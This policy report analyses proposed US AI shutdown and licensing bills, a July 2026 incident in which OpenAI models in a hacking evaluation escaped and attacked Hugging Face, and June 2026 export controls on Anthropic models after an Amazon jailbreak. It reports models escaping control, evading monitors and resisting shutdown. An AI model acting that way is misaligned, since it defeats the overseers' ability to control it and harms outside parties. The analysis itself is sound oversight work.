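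### The incident before the kill-switch bill

The escape of OpenAI's models came to light in mid-July 2026, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It had been measuring models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. The company said it was adding stronger protections around future training and tests.

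Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after the disclosure, and Lieu cited the hack as a reason for it. They had already written the bill by then; its text carries a print date of 13 July. The bill is a good example of Kingdon's point that a solution can be older than the problem.

The bill may not cover the incident. An order requires a "covered incident", and the definition excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) or "other structured testing". OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models attacked an outside company, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company that wanted to resist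 an order would start by arguing that this exclusion still applied.

### How the FRONTIER Act's orders would work

In the July 2026 text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that one of these activities presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

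The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
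- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when officials serve it on the developer. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too immediate. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To act for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding for each renewal.

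The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the review unless the court suspends it. The civil penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violators could also face a criminal fine and up to 10 years in prison.

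The government could also miss its deadlines. If a developer applies for a hearing on day 10 and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Department of Commerce missed the deadline, it would lose its power over that danger until the facts changed. The drafters apparently assumed that the department could run a technical hearing on schedule during a national emergency.

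Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that after the July incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, was seeking new language on containing models and a committee session in September to amend the bill.

### The kill-switch bill and three less detailed proposals

The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

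This power can be used only after certain events have occurred. One trigger is conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they apply to actual losses rather than possible ones. Other triggers, which require no casualties, include interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that nobody responsible for the model intended.

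The two bills also protect companies differently. A Kill Switch order has no expiry date, but the company can immediately challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The company also has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if officials have not answered after five days. The FRONTIER Act's orders expire, but a company could spend 45 days under a mistaken order and lose many of its customers before a court could review whether the evidence supported it.

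Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, but the legislative text is still to come. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors call the bill a floor, so states could adopt stricter rules.

On 18 November, California's government published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

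The California plan could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reports. Shutdown orders are not among these duties. If Congress passed the July text, California might keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the power to make companies prove to an outsider that their shutdown systems work.

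Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (October 2026), which is based on reporting by Politico, the government could block a model's release only if the model risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, essentially the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A company spokesperson said the bill reflects proposals Anthropic had been making to lawmakers since June. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in a high threshold, though a single decision-maker would also spare any developer from conflicting orders. A power that covered only releases would not have applied to the unreleased model in the July incident.

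### Noticing the danger in time

An order can prevent harm only if somebody first notices the danger and convinces an official. The FRONTIER Act relies partly on the outside bodies that would check the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these bodies must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that it exists. If a body takes a month to recognise a danger, the Secretary could therefore learn of it a month and three days after it arose.

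Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Officials could act sooner if they heard from someone else, such as the victim. In July the victim, Hugging Face, went public first, and days passed before the public learned whose models were responsible. Hugging Face is an AI company whose staff know what an AI agent's activity looks like, but a regional hospital might have mistaken the same activity for an ordinary break-in.

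Detection would probably be slowest in an AI-assisted biological attack. People fall ill days after exposure, and investigators would need even longer to establish that the attackers had used a model, let alone which one. By then the attackers would no longer need the model, so shutting it down would not stop that attack. An order could still prevent a second attack, which might be reason enough to issue it.

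Loss of control creates a different problem, because the developer's monitoring is usually the best evidence of what a model is doing. A model that hides its actions from that monitoring damages the evidence an official would need for a finding. The Kill Switch Act treats such concealment as a ground for an order, but someone has to discover the concealment before an official can act on it.

Officials also have to identify the real emergency among many reports. The Governor of California counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. None led to a catastrophe of the kind the FRONTIER Act describes. Officials who shut down a model after each incident would soon lose political support, but if they got used to waiting, they might wait too long in a real emergency. Provisional orders help because they let the Secretary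 act on incomplete evidence and correct a mistake within weeks.

### Finding a company that controls every copy

The drafts work best against a model that exists only on servers its developer owns or rents. Other cases are harder, as the table shows. Its entries are inferences from the two House bills.

| Where the dangerous copy runs | Whom an order could reach | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
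| The developer's own or rented servers | The developer, and cloud companies working with it | Nothing, if the shutdown works |
| Anyone's servers, after an open release | The original developer | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| A thief's servers | The company that lost the weights | The stolen copy |
| A foreign company's servers | Its American affiliates and partners, if it has any | The service abroad |

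An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover versions that anyone makes by modifying the model, and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A stranger who downloads published weights and runs them alone is not acting in concert with any of these parties. Officials might argue that someone who retrains a published model becomes a frontier developer, since the bill counts the original training run towards the 10²⁶ threshold. Even if they succeeded, they would need to find that person and serve a separate order. The July text makes the argument harder, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to a "subsection (l)" that the definitions section doesn't contain. The reference is presumably left over from earlier numbering, and a judge would probably overlook it.

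The Kill Switch Act covers fewer people. It applies only to companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or similar means and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. It does not cover a criminal group with stolen weights or a small foreign laboratory that gives its model away.

Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each (a common compressed format), takes up about a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the weights, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave some room for the calculations. Training such a model would take about 30,000 of those chips for three months. Investigators who could easily find the data centre where a company trained a model might never find two servers in a rented room. Two servers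 could handle only a tiny fraction of the original model's users, which limits some kinds of harm but does little to limit the help the model could give to one group planning an attack.

Copies are also hard to recall. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, and some of the links came down, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. LLaMA was weak by today's standards and did no catastrophic damage. If a more dangerous model leaked, a government that ordered its removal would have the same problem retrieving copies.

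Foreign models raise a problem of jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, so it could legally apply to a Chinese company that sells to American customers. An American court could fine that company, but the company might have no assets in the United States to collect from. The Kill Switch Act permits investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law", so investigators depend on the host government.

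The FRONTIER Act would also remove some fallbacks. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The aim, presumably to protect companies from improvised measures such as the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, is reasonable. But read literally, the clause would also prevent officials from citing an imminent catastrophe to justify sanctions or an import ban against a foreign developer that sells to Americans. They could give a different reason, or the President could claim constitutional authority, and lawyers would then be arguing about the government's powers during the emergency.

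### Delivering the order and carrying it out

A FRONTIER Act order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer. They could do that by hand if the telephones and internet were down, because most of the leading American developers have offices in a few well-known places. The developer then has to reach the data centres running its models, and many of those belong to cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell access to other companies' models from their own servers. A network failure that cut the developer off from those servers could leave a model running in a data centre that nobody outside could contact.

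Data centre staff could turn off the power if they knew about the order and believed it was genuine. During a major cyberattack, they would have good reason to doubt an urgent message to shut everything down. Neither bill sets out how a cloud company should authenticate an order. The Department of Homeland Security could cover this in its rules under the Kill Switch Act, and regular drills would be a small burden compared with discovering the gap in a crisis.

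Under the Kill Switch Act, the failure that triggers a shutdown order can also prevent the company from carrying it out. The first trigger the Act lists is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down. In that case, the mechanism for stopping the model has already failed, and the government responds by ordering the company to stop the model. The list of possible actions is open-ended, so the Secretary could require something more drastic, such as disconnecting the building. That would work only if the company had kept a way to do it that did not depend on the software the model had interfered with.

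An investment crash could weaken the same shutdown capability less visibly. A failing developer might dismiss the engineers who maintain its shutdown system, or sell its weights to another company. The FRONTIER Act covers the sale by binding successors, but this does not restore the lost staff.

Even a company that could obey a shutdown order might prefer not to. The U.S. House text allows fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day. If a shutdown would cost it most of that, paying the fine might be cheaper for a while. Prison is harder to treat as a business expense, so the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty may do more to make a rich company obey than either bill's fines.

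### When hospitals, banks and cyber defenders lose the model

Dependence on a model can be hard to see. A hospital may buy software for writing clinical notes from a supplier that sends the text to a large model through a cloud company. The model's developer knows its direct customer but may know nothing about the hospital. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to notify operators and users as far as practicable, but the notice might reach the software supplier and not the hospital, or arrive after the service had stopped.

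The effects of a sudden shutdown might resemble those of a faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but hospitals still postponed procedures, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some organisations needed days to restart their machines by hand. Shutting down an AI model would leave the computers working, so staff could return to older methods if they remembered them, but a provisional order could last for 45 days.

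The Kill Switch Act comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to dealing with this. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and also consider slowing a model down or disabling a single capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. These requirements would not oblige a hospital to have a backup, and an earlier version of the same model may have the same flaw.

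Another company's model is a better backup if that company has room for the extra users. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the demand and use 80 per cent of their capacity. If one shuts down, the other three can serve at most 94 per cent of the demand, so some users would lose service. Neither bill gives hospitals priority. The shortage would be much worse if officials suspected that several companies' models shared a flaw and restricted two of them at once.

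The decision to give an order ought to depend partly on these losses. Let p be the probability of disaster without an order, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm the order would prevent, and K the harm done by the shutdown itself. The order does more good than harm if

p × e × H > K

Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost $20 billion, while a shutdown would cost $1 billion. If the developer controls nearly every copy of the model, a shutdown order might prevent 90 per cent of the expected loss, or $1.8 billion. If criminals already have the weights, the order might prevent only 30 per cent, or $0.6 billion, which is less than the shutdown would cost. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require the Secretary to consider the cost of a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident,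 which is different from weighing that cost.

In a cyberattack, e could even be negative. Attackers might be using a stolen copy of the model while banks and power companies use the developer's service to find and fix the weaknesses under attack. An order to the developer would then cut off only the defenders. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to restrict a model for particular people or purposes, so an order could leave defenders with access, but the developer would have to know who its users are. In June, Anthropic had to suspend two models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, and telling a bank's security team from someone impersonating it may be no easier.

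The government also uses AI models, and in a war over Taiwan, or after a rival state had taken the lead in AI, military and intelligence agencies might depend on the model that safety officials wanted to stop. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still restrict the developer's other activities, but would be under heavy pressure to leave a useful model alone. A shutdown order is perhaps least likely in such crises, however strong the legal power is.

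Hospitals and banks in other countries would lose the service too. Politico reported in July that foreign governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over American models, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Those governments have less to fear from a narrow order with a published reason than from an unexplained one, but they would have no vote on either.

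### The case for shutdown orders

The strongest argument for the orders is that most frontier models run on a few companies' servers. Lieu argued in August that advanced closed-weight models, whose weights developers keep private, were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). An order to shut down such a model has a clear recipient. In July it would have been OpenAI, which had trained the models and was running the test.

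The power to order a shutdown adds more when a developer disagrees about the danger, or fears that competitors will take its customers if it stops alone, than when it cooperates. OpenAI would probably have stopped the models without an order, and a critic could say that the power adds little in such cases. But even a willing company may have contracts that oblige it to keep a service running, and a legal order gives it an excuse to stop. The Kill Switch Act would also make companies build and maintain the means of shutting down before anything goes wrong. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports the bill, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their systems.

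The earlier a shutdown order comes, the less of the problem with copies remains. The FRONTIER Act counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so the Secretary could block an open release while the developer still has the only copy. The power also covers internal use, so officials would not have to wait for a dangerous model to reach the public. The bill is weaker on theft. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions model storage, but an order can restrict only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could make continued use conditional on better security, but that would not help if a company had stopped using a model and was still storing it insecurely.

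Time limits address part of the concern about abuse. An official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could suspend its model for 45 days on a preliminary determination. To keep it suspended, the official would need a written finding that could survive in court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary must also rescind an order once the danger has passed. A first final order would end no later than day 135. Renewals are unlimited, so after that the company's protection depends on a judge's willingness to question the Secretary's evidence, and judges have often deferred to the executive on national security.

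## What happened when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

No shutdown bill has become law yet. The nearest thing to a test came in June 2026, about six weeks before members of Congress introduced the two main House bills, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from all customers, including American ones, and most customers waited more than two weeks to get access back.

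### From the Amazon report to the restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking).

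Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

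Accounts of what followed on Friday 12 June conflict. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull Fable 5 without giving details of the problem. Another source, familiar with the government's calls, said the company had brushed off the concerns. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those on the company's own staff. Anthropic cut off all customers that night.

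The two sides then talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, Miller (2026) reported that evening in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Reports differ slightly on when the controls ended, partly because some writers use the date of the legal decision and others use the date the service returned.

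### How a restriction on foreigners became a general shutdown

The order relied on Anthropic being able to tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in ...", and the order took effect immediately.

Nationality is harder to establish than location. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so Anthropic could probably have blocked most traffic from abroad quickly. But millions of foreign students and workers in the United States would still have had access, as would anyone abroad who disguised their address. Nationality is even harder to establish for business accounts, because a developer may know that a bank is its customer without knowing who works there. It knows even less about people who use the model through another company's software.

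Even a good check would have left the company at legal risk. If a model had 50 million foreign users and the check caught 99 per cent of them, half a million would still get through, and each could count as a violation. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. A company facing that risk has a strong reason to cut off all users.

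Commerce avoided the problem on 26 June by changing what Anthropic had to check. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed access for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic already knew which organisation held each account, so it could apply the new rule.

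| Stage | Customers allowed to use Mythos 5 | Customers allowed to use Fable 5 | What Anthropic had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June order, as written | American users at partner organisations | American users | Each user's nationality |
| 12 June order, as carried out | None | None | Nothing |
| 26 June letter | Listed organisations, including foreign staff | None | Which organisation held the account |
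| From 1 July | Approved partners | General public | No nationality check |

Officials may not have minded the wider shutdown. They had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, and one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). An order aimed at foreigners may have been the closest that export-control law allowed to the recall they wanted. Anthropic also had some choice in how to comply, and Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose for the company. No public document shows what Commerce expected when it sent the letter. If officials intended a targeted measure, it depended on the assumption about nationality, which failed on the first evening.

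### Why the government used export-control law

Congress had given no agency a specific power to recall a dangerous AI model, and an executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary testing. Export-control law allowed the government to act quickly. Under rules based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

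Export licensing suits a crate of machines, because the exporter knows what is in the crate, where it is going and who will receive it, and can apply for a licence before shipping. But in the June letter, the government told Anthropic to seek individually validated licences for a service that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The restriction also fit its legal basis awkwardly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

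The deeper dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Users send prompts and receive answers, but Anthropic's weights stay on servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably qualify. But Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

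The government could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking every foreign user. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the existing controls, since it passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

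A Biden administration rule that put model weights on the export-control list would have fitted the case better, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would have fitted the weights themselves better than ordinary use of a hosted model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Export-control law was attractive because it allowed the government to act quickly, but a determined company might have defeated the government's legal theory in court.

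### The dispute over the danger

The government argued that only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public, and that those safeguards had failed. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. If they were right, waiting for a slower legal process could have given attackers weeks to use them.

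Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from using an ability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

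Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from finding that the flaw was minor. It also reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that the jailbreak unlocked everything the safeguards were meant to block. Without the full evidence, an outsider can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something that Anthropic's account leaves out.

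Critics objected to the procedure as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after the release. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Skipping that review let Commerce act in a day, but it also removed a chance for another department to ask how Anthropic would identify foreigners.

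### Effects on customers, cyber defenders and allies

Customers lost access to the two newest models, but Anthropic's other models kept running. The new models had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them. The June restriction is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if hospitals or banks suddenly lost a model they had used for a year. Some disruption outlasted the order, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of customers' losses.

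The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". This could plausibly put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers could keep working with other models. The signatories' expertise makes their forecast of harm worth taking seriously, but the published accounts do not identify an attack that succeeded because defenders lost access, or count the flaws that went unfixed.

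Foreign defenders were in a similar position. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The June order did not name that model, so those institutions may have lost an upgrade but kept Mythos Preview. American organisations regained access first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore international partners' access to Mythos 5.

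The order showed allied governments that Washington could cut them off without warning. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU was assessing the practical consequences (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the episode when it announced that it was moving from the American data company Palantir to a domestic supplier. Governments seldom choose such a supplier in a few days, so the order probably strengthened an existing plan. The order's lasting effect on alliances is harder to separate from the effects of disputes over tariffs and other technology.

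The restrictions also influenced other AI companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this threat turned the process into licensing in practice. The government had still not published the framework by October, and developers can hardly prepare to carry out a restriction without knowing its scope. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

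### A test under easy conditions

Almost everything else the order needed was in place. Anthropic controlled the servers' access to the models, received the letter, and obeyed it within hours while publicly disagreeing with it. Networks and chip supplies were intact. No disaster was under way, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Officials and engineers could meet every day to negotiate lifting the restrictions.

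The quick shutdown is therefore weak evidence that an order would work against stolen weights, a defiant company or a model that resisted being turned off. The failure to sort users by nationality is more informative because it happened under good conditions. A crisis would leave less time for identity checks and might damage the records they rely on.

How much that matters depends on the crisis. If a model had escaped its developer's control, officials would probably want it off for everyone, and users' nationality would be irrelevant. In a cyberattack, defenders may need the model, so the order would have to be selective. The annex of 26 June shows that this is possible if the order names organisations the developer already knows. That list took two weeks to arrive, so an emergency plan that depends on such a list would need to have it ready beforehand.

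## What do licensing schemes assume?

Commerce improvised the June restriction because it had no procedure for deciding whether Fable 5 was safe before the public could use it. LawAI, a legal think tank, has criticised a response of this kind as a scramble that relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Licensing would supply a procedure in which a developer could not train or release a model until an authority had examined and approved it.

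The latest federal bill in this area is Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026, part of a larger AI safety package, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The independent monitors that Schiff had called for in September would evaluate and report risks inside every AI company. Monitors can watch a model throughout its development, whereas a licensing authority decides at fixed points, but monitors without the power to stop a release would have to persuade someone who has it.

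### From permits to licensed auditors

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and world governments held a summit on AI safety the same year. The most complete American licensing text from that period is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency, sorted AI systems by risk and required permits for the riskier ones. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary of the bill that also lists hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protections and emergency powers.

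Congress never adopted the model bill, but later bills share many of its parts. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems before disclosing essentially everything about them to a government evaluation programme, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. The bill postpones permits; its text on Congress.wiki instead calls for a plan, based on the programme's test results, that would recommend licensing requirements and outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

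The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 keeps emergency powers and civil penalties but drops permits for models, and the sponsors' summary includes no hardware monitoring. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a section of the June discussion draft, but none of the July bill's nine sections deals with it.

Interest in letting the government refuse permission has since revived. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal went further with a framework that would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter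 System to Rein in AI*).

Two companies have also published schemes. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, models must undergo a government evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. Khan, who examined the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

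| Text | Who would examine the model | Could the examiner stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | A new federal agency | Yes, by refusing a permit |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | A government evaluation programme | The developer must disclose first |
| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | Government testing regime | Yes |
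| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A licensed private body | No, but it can refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Government evaluators | Through an emergency authority |

### How an application would proceed

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell access to it. Under a permit scheme, it would first work out whether the law covers the model. It would then give the authority its safety plan, its own test results and some form of access to the model. The 2025 Senate bill would require the company to hand over the training data, the weights and the architecture. Government evaluators would test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, break into networks or escape its developer's control. The authority would then approve the release, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

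A permit to release a model comes too late to have prevented the July escape of OpenAI's unreleased model. A permit to train comes earlier, but the authority must grant it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Monitors of the kind Schiff described in September could cover the period in between, when a company is training a model and using it internally.

If the authority misses its deadline, OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead, while a strict permit scheme would make it wait. American chemicals law has used both rules. From 1976 a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on each chemical first, and within months several hundred applications were waiting. Depending on the rule, an overloaded AI evaluator would therefore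 either let unexamined models through or hold up safe ones.

The FRONTIER Act would license examiners, called IVOs. An organisation applying to become an IVO would send the government a plan covering its test methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get faults corrected, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Under the July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

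Each very large developer would then have to retain an IVO for ongoing assessments, and the IVO could see unredacted records at any time. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer could launch a product before the IVO made that judgement.

### Finding enough evaluators

All of these schemes need people who understand frontier models, know how to test them and don't depend on the companies they examine. Most people with that experience got it by working at those companies. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them, but under a looser one, former staff could judge their old colleagues' work.

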